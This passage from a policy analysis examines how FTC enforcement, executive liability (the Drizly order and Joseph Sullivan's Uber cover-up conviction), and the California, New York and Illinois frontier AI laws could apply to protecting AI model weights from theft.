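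The order's ban on misleading statements about security binds only Drizly and the people acting for it. If Drizly's chief executive later ran another company that made a false security claim, that claim would be an ordinary first violation of Section 5. The FTC can write such a ban for an individual. In July 2026, in a case over the marketing of cryptocurrency accounts, a former officer accepted an order that barred him from misrepresenting a platform's collateral, security, liquidity or insurance, according to Orrick. An individual ban would be the more natural remedy for an AI executive whose company had made false claims about the protection of its model weights.

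### The commissioners' disagreement

Wilson supported the case against Drizly but dissented from naming Rellas. She pointed out that the complaint did not allege that he ran the company's security day to day, had any expertise in it or made decisions about security policy. The order would bind Drizly equally without him. She argued that chief executives deal with hundreds of issues, and that companies are better placed than regulators to decide which ones need a chief executive's regular attention.

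In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2022) replied for herself and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya that "overseeing a big company is not an excuse to subordinate legal duties". She also noted that executives sometimes move from company to company despite a poor record. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter also wanted to help ensure that corporate leaders meet their obligations, according to MLex's *US FTC Commissioner Slaughter says Drizly CEO included in data breach settlement*.

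Wilson was right that naming Rellas added nothing to Drizly's duties, but that doesn't answer Khan's point about his next company. Wilson's argument about busy executives is stronger for a firm with 100,000 employees than for one with 360, where the chief executive personally hired the senior team. But the majority's reasoning has too few limits. Almost any chief executive might change jobs, so that possibility can't explain why the FTC should name one and not another.

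Axios' *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach* (2022) reports that the agency had faced criticism for leaving Mark Zuckerberg out of its Cambridge Analytica settlement. Facebook's 2019 order did, however, require him to certify compliance. Khan had promised to name more executives. Yet in the FTC's description of the later GoDaddy settlement, the security duties fall on the company, and the same is true in Inside Privacy's summary of the proposed Nomad order. It is unclear whether the FTC has since imposed a Drizly-style duty on an executive in any other security case.

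### The breach that Uber hid

The FTC said Drizly should have known the danger of storing keys in code, partly because the agency's 2018 complaint against Uber had described the same mistake. (Uber bought Drizly in 2021, after the breach.) In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's Amazon cloud storage in public code on GitHub and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC opened an investigation. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as its chief security officer in 2015. He gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security and testified about its use of encryption.

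In October 2016 hackers breached Uber again in almost the same way. They got into its private GitHub account, found keys in the code and downloaded unencrypted data, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The breach exposed records of 57 million passengers and drivers in all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*.

Uber's "bug bounty" programme paid outside researchers who reported flaws. Sullivan and a group of staff used it to pay the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that recast the break-in as research and omitted that they had taken data. According to the court's amended opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel,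 though he told colleagues that he had. He then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted.

The concealment lasted about a year. After Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC had already accepted a settlement over Uber's security, but it withdrew its acceptance, added the 2016 breach to its complaint and drew up a new agreement with more reporting duties. Under the new agreement, reached in 2018, Uber had to run a privacy programme with outside audits. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the states.

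### What Sullivan's crime was

Prosecutors charged Sullivan with obstructing the FTC's investigation and with misprision of a felony, here for concealing the hackers' crime. They added wire fraud charges but dropped them before trial. Uber avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecutors convict him. The jury found him guilty of both remaining charges on October 5, 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up*. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

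Neither charge depended on how well Sullivan had protected Uber's data. Uber repeated its 2014 mistake more than a year after he arrived, which reflects poorly on a security chief but isn't a crime. To convict him of obstruction, the jury had to find that he knew of the FTC's investigation and corruptly tried to impede it. There would have been no cover-up to prosecute if he had told the agency about the second breach and corrected Uber's statements, though he might have lost his job.

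In his *Petition* (2026) to the Supreme Court, Sullivan argued that the judge should have told jurors to look for a link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) accepted that the law requires such a link but said the existing instructions had conveyed it. It quoted Sullivan's reaction to the breach, "we can't let this get out," and answered his claim that he was only doing his job by noting that Uber fired him when it learned the facts.

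A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025, in an opinion by McKeown (2025), *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*. The court amended the opinion that November and refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it (*Order List*, June 29, 2026).

Two of the appeals court's answers matter to other security chiefs. Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges replied that access must be authorised when it happens. Otherwise, a hacker could steal data, demand money and insist on retroactive permission as part of the deal. Sullivan also argued that he had disclosed the breach to Kalanick, but this did not help him because Uber's duty was to inform the FTC.

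The court didn't decide whether an employee with no personal duty to disclose can obstruct an agency merely by staying silent. It didn't need to, because Uber conceded that it had owed the FTC the information, and the judges were sure that the jury had found Sullivan responsible for Uber's failure to provide it.

### What each kind of liability rewards

A duty like Rellas's gives an executive a reason to spend money on security before a breach. If Rellas's next company has no security programme, the FTC can seek penalties from him personally even if no breach has occurred. Criminal liability for concealment matters only after a breach. It gives executives more reason to disclose but, like a reporting duty, does nothing about thefts that nobody detects, so it works better alongside a duty to monitor.

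Holding executives liable for weak security can also give them more reason to hide a breach. Suppose that disclosing a data theft would cost a security chief $1 million in future pay, and that a hidden theft has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. A security chief who cared only about money would hide the theft unless the punishment for hiding it was equivalent to losing more than $10 million, because 10 percent of $10 million is $1 million. If disclosure also exposed the chief to liability for the weak security that allowed the theft, disclosing it might cost $1.5 million, and the punishment for hiding it would have to exceed $15 million.

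The problem is worse for stolen model weights because the theft is less likely to be discovered. Uber's secret emerged after a new chief executive arrived, which may never happen at a developer whose founders stay in charge. At a 1 percent chance of discovery, the same punishment would have to be worth more than $100 million. Real people have consciences and fear prison more than fines, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. They still suggest that an executive who promptly reports a theft should get substantial credit in any case over the security failure itself.

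The judge who sentenced Sullivan seems to have worried that probation would look too mild. He said that if he had a similar case the next day, the defendant would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis".

### A frontier developer's chief executive

The chief executive of a frontier developer would almost certainly have authority to control its security, which is all the FTC needs for an order. The Drizly theory would still be a poor fit for a developer with an experienced security chief and a large team, because it depended on nobody senior being in charge of security. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence like that in InfoTrax, such as an email in which the chief executive overruled the security chief and let 500 more employees copy the weights to meet a launch date.

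An order that follows a person to a new company makes sense in an industry where researchers and executives often leave one developer to start another. But Rellas's terms would need to change. A new laboratory might have a very dangerous model but no consumer product, which would put it below the threshold of 25,000 consumers. The order could instead cover any business that spends more than a set amount, perhaps $50 million, on training a model. A company could also train a model and lose it before the 180-day deadline, so the protections should be in place before the weights exist.

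### The security chief, and the fear of driving good people away

Sullivan's conviction is relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI, which received FTC demands about security incidents in October 2026. An executive who knew of the FTC's investigation and approved a false answer about stolen model weights could face the same obstruction charge. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

Prosecutors would have a harder case against an executive at a developer that no agency is investigating. Obstruction requires a pending proceeding, and the developer might have no duty to report stolen weights to anyone. Misprision would remain possible, since hacking is a felony, but the government would have to prove that the executive knew the hacking was a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. In Sullivan's case, the court could cite his years as a prosecutor as evidence of this knowledge,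 but few security chiefs have that background.

Security specialists may reasonably object that personal liability will discourage the best of them from running security at frontier developers. A security chief there faces state attackers who might get past an excellent defence, and often can't set the budget, hire enough staff or delay a launch. A specialist with other offers could choose an employer that state attackers are less likely to target. Developers would then have to pay more, or hire people who understood the risk less well. There is little evidence on how large this effect would be.

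The objection is much weaker for liability for concealment, because a rule against lying to a federal agency should mostly deter people a developer shouldn't hire. An honest security chief can avoid that liability by telling investigators the truth, however bad the breach was. They may still want their own lawyer, because the company's interests can differ from theirs, as Uber's did when it agreed to help prosecute Sullivan.

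The objection is strongest against civil liability for weak security, and the FTC could meet much of it by choosing whom to name. The duty to fund and staff security should fall on the chief executive, who controls the money. Placing it on the security chief would punish someone for decisions made above them. Wilson noticed the same gap in Rellas's order, which has no provision for a board or a more senior executive making it impossible for him to comply. An order for an AI developer could let a security chief comply by putting each request in writing and telling the FTC when the company refused it. That would also give the security chief more power inside the company, since the FTC could read the record of any refusal.

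## Written security rules compared with case-by-case enforcement

A chief executive who wants to avoid an order like Rellas's needs to know what security the law requires. A written rule sets out a company's duties in advance. Under case-by-case enforcement, an agency charges one company at a time, and other companies have to work out the standard from the agency's complaints and settlements. The FTC has mostly relied on individual cases, but it also has a written security rule for financial firms, and three states have passed laws for frontier developers.

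### Whether settlements work like common law

Judges build common law by deciding disputes and following earlier decisions. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued that the FTC's settlements work in much the same way. Courts had decided very few of the agency's privacy cases in more than fifteen years, but companies read the settlements and used them as a guide. They also think that settlements give companies fair notice of what the law requires. The FTC used its own record this way against Drizly, citing its complaint against Uber as a reason Drizly should have known not to store keys in code.

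Gus Hurwitz (*Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*) and other critics reply that settlements no court has tested bind only the companies that sign them. In *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law”*, the International Center for Law & Economics doubted that the FTC's more than 50 separate complaints and settlements amounted to common law, because the FTC's process is so different from a civil trial. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) cites the eighteenth-century English judge Lord Mansfield, who thought common law consisted of general principles and cases only illustrated them. A settlement with a hotel chain lists what that chain must do, and the FTC is free to demand something else from the next chain.

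Settlements are also a poor guide to who would have won at trial. A company that is certain it would win will probably still settle if a trial would cost $5 million and complying with an order would cost $2 million. Other companies will then see an order that makes the FTC's theory look correct. They rarely see the opposite result, because FTC staff usually don't publish their reasons when they close an investigation, whereas a judge who rules for a company explains why its security was good enough.

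In *Veridian Credit Union v. Eddie Bauer* (2017), a federal court in Washington state accepted the FTC's settlements as a kind of common law. Andrews (2017) objected in *Federal Court's Embrace of FTC Data-Breach Settlements as “Common Law”* that the agency was using privately negotiated agreements to announce new duties. The Third Circuit had been more cautious in *Wyndham*, where it found the FTC's complaints more useful as notice than its consent orders. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, a comment in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the FTC has not given companies fair notice.

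Solove and Hartzog correctly describe how companies and their lawyers behave, but their critics are right that nobody can safely rely on the result. The disagreement matters little for ordinary security flaws, because the FTC has objected to default passwords since 2005. It matters much more for model weights, because the FTC has no settlement about them and the first developer it charged would learn the standard from the complaint against it.

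### The Safeguards Rule for financial firms

The FTC's Safeguards Rule, in force since 2003, covers financial businesses outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The original rule required each firm to have a security programme suited to its size and risks. Like the FTC's early consent orders, it left most of the details to the firm.

The FTC made the rule more specific in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) by adding provisions on access controls, authentication and encryption. Firms must also write down their risks, prepare an incident response plan and appoint a "qualified individual" to run the security programme, according to Valdetero and Pedersen in *With Updated Safeguards Rule, FTC Signals New Wave of Cybersecurity Enforcement*. Smaller firms are exempt from some of these duties. Two commissioners, Noah Phillips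 and Christine Wilson, dissented because they feared that firms would spend money on satisfying a checklist instead of dealing with their own particular risks.

The new duties have exceptions. Under the FTC's *16 CFR 314.4* (2025), a firm must encrypt customer information that it stores or sends over an outside network. If encryption is infeasible, the firm can use another effective safeguard that the qualified individual approves. That person can also approve, in writing, a substitute for multi-factor authentication. The exceptions let firms adopt technology that the FTC didn't foresee, but the qualified individual who grants them answers to the firm.

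Since May 13, 2024, firms have also had to tell the FTC when someone acquires unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers without authorisation, under an amendment in the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023). Encrypted information counts as unencrypted if the intruder also got the key. If an intruder had access to unencrypted information, the firm must presume the intruder took it unless reliable evidence shows otherwise.

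That presumption would be very useful for model weights. If the law presumed a theft whenever an intruder reached the weights, a developer would need good logs to avoid reporting one. A rule for weights would have to drop the 500-consumer threshold, which is based on the number of customer records.

There is little evidence on whether the Safeguards Rule has improved security. No published study appears to compare breaches at covered firms before and after the 2021 amendments. The breach reports can't provide that comparison, because firms only began filing them after most of the new safeguards were mandatory. Equifax was subject to the original rule in 2017 and still failed to patch its systems, which suggests that a general duty to run a security programme is not enough. The FTC charged Equifax with breaking the rule but couldn't fine it for doing so, because the 1999 banking law behind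 the rule doesn't give the agency that power.

### Why there is no general security rule

Congress told the FTC to write security standards for financial firms and let it use the ordinary procedure of publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final rule. To write a rule for businesses in general, the FTC would have to use the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. According to Szoka, it stopped using that law for new rules after Congress added more procedural steps in 1980. Under the act, the FTC must first publish an advance notice that describes the problem and possible solutions. It can then propose a rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and must offer hearings with cross-examination, which make the process slow. A company can later ask a court to strike down the rule for lack of evidence.

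The FTC took the first step toward a written rule in August 2022, when it published an advance notice on "commercial surveillance and data security" that asked the public 95 questions. It had not proposed a rule by January 2025, when its leadership changed with the new administration. It is unclear whether the Commission has formally withdrawn the notice.

A general rule would let the FTC seek penalties for a company's first violation, but it would be an awkward way to protect model weights. The FTC can use Magnuson-Moss only against unfair or deceptive practices, so it would have the same difficulty showing that a theft of weights is likely to injure consumers as it would in an individual unfairness case. It would also need reason to believe that weak protection of weights is prevalent, which is hard to establish when only a few companies train frontier models and the FTC has never brought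 a case about their weights.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

State legislatures don't have to follow Magnuson-Moss or show that a practice injures consumers. California passed the first of three state AI laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The laws' main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

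| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must publish and follow a safety framework | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
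| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws require the framework to cover the developer's practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. New York's law requires developers to describe these practices "in detail". None of the laws sets a minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by publishing and following a plan that would stop only amateurs. The word "unreleased" probably covers all weights that a developer keeps private, but a developer might argue that it has "released" any model it sells to the public.

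The laws are stronger on false statements. They bar a large developer from making materially false or misleading claims about whether it follows its framework, and the ban doesn't mention consumers or purchases. California's attorney general could therefore act on a false claim about access to weights even if no customer had read it. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 19 times the FTC's and applies to a first violation, but it is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework. The laws also excuse a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, while an honest mistake can still be deceptive under Section 5.

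Most thefts of weights would not trigger the reporting duty. All three laws require developers to report a theft as such only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer wouldn't have to report the theft if a foreign government copied the weights and used them only for research, or if criminals used the copy to steal $900 million without hurting anyone. The weights might have been abroad for years before an injury made the theft reportable.

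Employees may reveal more than these incident reports do. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation. Before any theft occurred, a security engineer at a large developer could tell the FTC that the company wasn't following its published plan for securing its model weights.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises California's SB 53 because a developer can change its policy by publishing a new version. The developer must justify a material change within 30 days but doesn't need the state's approval. The group preferred New York's original bill, which would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections. New York dropped that requirement when it rewrote the law in 2026. It also cut the maximum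 penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move towards independent verification. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may allow this only on its own premises and without note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so the public sees much more than it does of most assessments under FTC orders.

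The Illinois auditor only has to check whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following a framework the developer wrote itself. As with the assessments of Google and Facebook, a company can set a low standard and pass. Unlike the FTC under its recent orders, Illinois doesn't approve the auditor. The law requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier model safety, but not to anyone who knows how to break into a data centre.

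### Federal pressure on the state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm later warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for AI also called for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

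Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite that opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need an act of Congress or a court ruling. For now, the three laws are a de facto national standard because developers operate their models nationwide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

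The laws have had little time to produce results. It is unclear whether California has sought a penalty under SB 53, and the duties in the other two states were not yet in force in November 2026. If Congress overrode all three laws without replacing them, developers could stop publishing their frameworks. The FTC could still act against a deceptive claim to customers, but it would have fewer public claims to check.

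### One developer and a new method of attack

Suppose a developer has the kind of protection that RAND's SL3 describes, with a short access list, encrypted copies and two independent layers of defence. In March a foreign intelligence agency finds a way to read weights from the memory of the chips that run the model, where the weights must be unencrypted. A researcher publishes the same method in June. The developer does nothing, and in September the agency steals its best model.

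Under a rule that only listed safeguards, the developer could have every one of them and still lose the weights without breaking the rule. Regulators would have to amend the list, and the FTC took 18 years to make its first major revision to the Safeguards Rule. But the Safeguards Rule also requires firms to keep reassessing their risks and adjust their programmes. Under a similar duty for weights, the developer would be in violation for ignoring the June publication. It would have a good defence if the theft had happened in April, when only the spies knew about the method.

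Under case-by-case enforcement, the FTC wouldn't have to amend a rule. It could argue that by September reasonable security included responding to a published attack. The developer could reply that nobody had told it how quickly to respond, since the 30-day deadline in Zoom's order binds only Zoom. The FTC would also have to show that the theft was likely to injure consumers. Other developers might wait a long time to learn what the FTC expects, since Drizly's final order came two and a half years after its breach.

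Under the state laws, the result would depend on what the developer had promised. If its framework committed it only to the SL3 measures, it would have kept its word, and an auditor in Illinois could find that it had complied. If it had also promised to review new attack methods every month but had not done so, it could owe a penalty. If two developers ignored the same warning, the state could punish only the one that had promised more.

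A written list gives developers the clearest notice, and a reasonableness standard adapts most easily to new attacks. The state laws reward paper compliance the most, because each developer writes the standard it has to meet. But the laws make that standard public, so customers and researchers can see when it is low.

### A rule for security and deception law for claims

A better rule would combine fixed duties with a general one. The fixed duties would cover precautions that are unlikely to go out of date, such as keeping an inventory of every copy of the weights, limiting who can access them, storing access logs for a year and running simulated thefts. The general duty could have a deadline: for example, a developer would have to fix a weakness within 30 days of a published attack or government warning, or explain in writing why its existing defences were enough.

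Recent FTC consent orders already mix general and specific obligations so that the orders can last through 20 years of changing technology, according to the Atlantic Council's study of 47 cases, also published by DFRLab (2024). A rule would extend that approach to AI developers that had never broken the law. It should also require them to report any unauthorised access to model weights confidentially, even if no one has been harmed yet.

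Deception law would then cover what developers tell their customers about the rule. If a developer told a bank that it complied with the rule, the FTC could check that claim against the rule's list of duties, much as it did with Privacy Shield. A claim that went beyond the rule, such as resistance to state attackers, would still need its own evidence.

One drawback is that developers might do only what the rule requires. A company that met it could advertise its compliance, spend nothing more on security and avoid any riskier claim. The simulated thefts would partly correct for this, because a developer whose weights were stolen in every exercise would have to fix the problem even if it had all the listed safeguards. Foreign spies could also read a public rule and plan around it. Regulators could publish only the main duties and keep the technical details confidential, but customers would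 then know less about what compliance meant.

The revenue threshold in the state laws would suit such a rule poorly, because a laboratory with $100 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as a larger rival's, and a thief would have just as much reason to steal it. A small laboratory might not be able to afford full SL3 protection, but it could afford to keep an inventory and a short access list.

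Congress could order the FTC or another agency to write the rule through the ordinary procedure, as it did for financial firms. New York might be able to act sooner, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). That department investigated the 2020 Twitter hack and already has detailed cybersecurity rules for financial companies. It is unclear whether the new office could set minimum standards for protecting model weights, and a developer would probably challenge any attempt to do so.

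## The FTC's technical capacity and its independence from the White House

An agency would need to be able to tell good protection of model weights from bad, whether it relied on a written rule or sued without one. The FTC has about 1,200 people to cover most of the American economy. Since June 2026, the president has been able to dismiss its commissioners for any reason.

### Staff and money

The FTC had 1,292 full-time staff in fiscal 2024 and 1,225 in fiscal 2025, according to FTC figures. Congress then cut the agency's budget by about 10 percent, from $425.7 million to $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, and approved 1,100 positions, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026).

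In 2025, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that around 1,100 employees was a healthy number for the agency's funding, Jody Godoy of Reuters reported. But in 2026 he told MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits and the need for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals justified a budget increase to $426.7 million. It is unclear what Congress has approved for fiscal 2027, which began in October.

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows how the agency would have divided its people and money in fiscal 2026 without the cut:

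| Part of the FTC | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Identity Protection, which investigates data security | 71 | $17.8 million |
| Enforcement, which monitors compliance with consumer protection orders | 59 | $14.8 million |
| Merger and joint venture enforcement | 224 | $61.0 million |
| Whole agency | 1,183 | $425.7 million |

The privacy division's yearly budget is less than $20 million, while RAND allowed $10 million for a single SL4 attack. The division would only have to judge whether a developer could repel such an attack, but it would have to do so alongside its other work on privacy and identity theft. An order against an AI developer would also add to the agency's compliance work, which in fiscal 2025 covered more than 360 matters involving about 1,700 defendants.

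A case about model weights would be a weak candidate for these resources. Commissioner Mark Meador told the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2026 that the agency's limited power to recover money affects which investigations it pursues, according to the transcript in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026). A weights case would need costly experts and would probably return nothing to consumers, while a case about hidden fees can produce refunds.

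### The Office of Technology

Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, created an Office of Technology in February 2023. The FTC (2023) said the office would support investigations and policy work under the agency's chief technologist, Stephanie Nguyen. FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology* reported that the office would double the number of technologists at the FTC. The FTC said it could no longer rely solely on bringing in experts case by case.

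Technologists also worked elsewhere in the agency. The acknowledgements in the FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024) include technologists and practitioners in the economics, competition and consumer protection bureaus and the privacy division.

The office still exists, but in May 2026 the FTC's *Bureau Directors* page listed only an acting chief technology officer, Ian Mason. The agency's budget plan has no separate line for the office, so outsiders can't tell how many technologists remain. Ferguson told senators that the FTC had slightly more than 75 economists with doctorates. They could help weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents, but they couldn't determine whether the safeguard works.

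### The skills that a weights case needs

In 2023 the FTC planned to recruit specialists in data security, software engineering, artificial intelligence and several other fields. Those skills suit the failings in its past cases, such as default passwords and unpatched servers. A state attacker has other ways in:

| Question about a developer's weights | Expertise needed | In the 2023 hiring plan? |
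|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the file, and would the logs show it? | Data security | Yes |
| Does the software that runs the model expose the weights? | Software engineering | Yes |
| Can an attacker read the weights from a chip's memory? | Hardware security | Not listed |
| Could a foreign agency bribe or threaten an engineer? | Insider threats | Not listed |
| Which methods are foreign agencies using now? | Classified intelligence | Not listed |

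The FTC's list gave only examples, so some of its staff may have the skills missing from the list. The gap also matters less for narrow claims, such as how many people can copy the weights. To contest a claim that the weights would survive an SL5 operation, the FTC would need people who understand all five rows. It could ask for the developer's evidence without them, but someone would still have to judge its quality.

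### Borrowed expertise

The FTC can hire outside experts for a particular case, as it did in *Neovi* to show that banks offered a safer service for less. Hiring them takes money, and Godoy reported that the agency had cut its contract spending by more than $6 million in 2025, with help from two workers from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. It is unclear whether any of the cuts affected security expertise. More money also wouldn't remove conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know most about guarding frontier models presumably work for the developers or hope to.

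Assessors under consent orders cost the FTC almost nothing, because the company pays them. But they start work only after the company is under an order, so they can't help staff decide whether to bring the first case.

Other agencies have some of the knowledge the FTC lacks. The FTC already cooperates with criminal investigators, though much of the help goes from the FTC to them. In fiscal 2025, its staff worked on about 46 new formal requests from these investigators, 33 of them federal. In a case about model weights, the FTC would need help from intelligence agencies, but secret information is hard to use against a company that is entitled to see and challenge the evidence.

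A tip from an intelligence agency could still help the FTC build a case without using classified documents in court. If the intelligence agency told cleared FTC staff that spies had entered through a particular contractor, the FTC could demand the contractor's access records from the developer and base its case on those. But the FTC would depend on another part of the government deciding to share the tip.

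The FTC already has a small role in keeping data from foreign governments. In February 2026 it warned 13 data brokers about a 2024 law that bars them from giving foreign adversaries access to Americans' sensitive data, according to Mondaq. Several of the brokers appeared to be selling data on people's military status. The FTC can find out who received data by reading contracts and transfer records, which is a different task from judging whether a company could have kept a spy out.

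Ferguson has argued that the FTC becomes less expert as its work moves away from competition, fraud and traditional consumer protection. He was rejecting a proposal to make the agency oversee college sports, but the argument applies at least as well to overseeing defences against foreign intelligence agencies. It doesn't apply to a case over a false statement that a customer relied on, because that is traditional consumer protection even if the statement concerns an AI model.

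### The firings and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The law let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He alleged none of these faults and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

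Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In that case, President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner without giving a legal cause, and the Supreme Court ruled the firing unlawful. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so the commissioner did not have to answer to the president.

On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, and sues on behalf of the United States. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that these are all executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise them.

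The majority kept only one part of *Humphrey's Executor*, the observation that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the rule, and overruled anything beyond it. It did not decide whether the rule covers the Federal Reserve or some specialised courts, such as the Tax Court. These possible exceptions don't help the FTC, because the Court placed its work "well within the heartland of executive power".

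Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to Ballotpedia, she argued that Congress may limit the grounds for removing commissioners, citing the Constitution's text, its history and the Court's precedents. She also warned that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to make decisions using nonpartisan expertise, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

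Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but wrote separately to call for stricter limits on the powers that Congress gives the executive, according to Mayer Brown (2026). His opinion doesn't change the law, but if the Court later adopted his view, a company could argue that Section 5's ban on "unfair" practices gives the FTC too much freedom to decide what the law means, although Congress narrowed unfairness with a three-part test in 1994.

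The firings left the FTC without any Democrats. Meador joined in April 2025, and another Republican, Melissa Holyoak, later left for a law enforcement post. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reported two commissioners in July 2026, both Republicans. Ferguson was still chairman in October. He had told senators in April that Trump had a nominee for a third seat, and it is unclear whether the Senate has confirmed that person.

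### Rytr and the case that control weakens enforcement

The FTC's treatment of Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, is the clearest sign that White House policy affects the agency's AI orders. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool's feature for generating customer reviews produced detailed reviews containing claims the user had never supplied, which could deceive shoppers. Rytr accepted an order to stop selling review-writing services.

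In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order that December, about a year after making it final. It said the order burdened innovation and that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation.

Ferguson had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, under President Biden, because he thought it punished a company for selling a tool that other people might misuse. He may therefore have cancelled the order because of his own view of the law, using the Action Plan as the occasion. This is hard to distinguish from White House influence, because a president who can choose and dismiss commissioners will tend to have ones who already agree with him.

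A Commission that rejected the Rytr complaint would probably be sceptical of an unfairness case over stolen model weights, because that case would also blame a company for what other people might do with its model. A deception case is different because the developer itself would have made the false statement.

Ferguson told senators that the FTC must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" and that broad early regulation would kill innovation. He also sits on a White House AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described as more concerned with American industry's leadership than with regulation. He therefore helps promote an industry that his agency is investigating. His seat on the task force could give the FTC more contact with officials who understand foreign espionage, but it also gives him a reason to worry about how a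 case would affect American companies' lead.

### Cases that continued

The FTC has continued to enforce security promises under Ferguson. It finalised the orders against GoDaddy and Illuminate and brought the case against Nomad. It has also challenged claims about AI products. Workado advertised that its tool was 98 percent accurate at detecting AI-written text, but independent testing put the figure at 53 percent, and the FTC required the company to stop making misleading claims. IAPP described the FTC's approach as hands-off on AI governance but active against fraud and deceptive marketing. A false claim about the protection of model weights would fall into the second category.

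The demands that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 are stronger evidence, because these are two of the country's most important AI companies. Ferguson's seat on the task force didn't prevent the demands. But an investigation commits the agency to very little. If the FTC closes it quietly, the public may never learn whether it did so because the companies had complied with the law or because the White House had lost interest.

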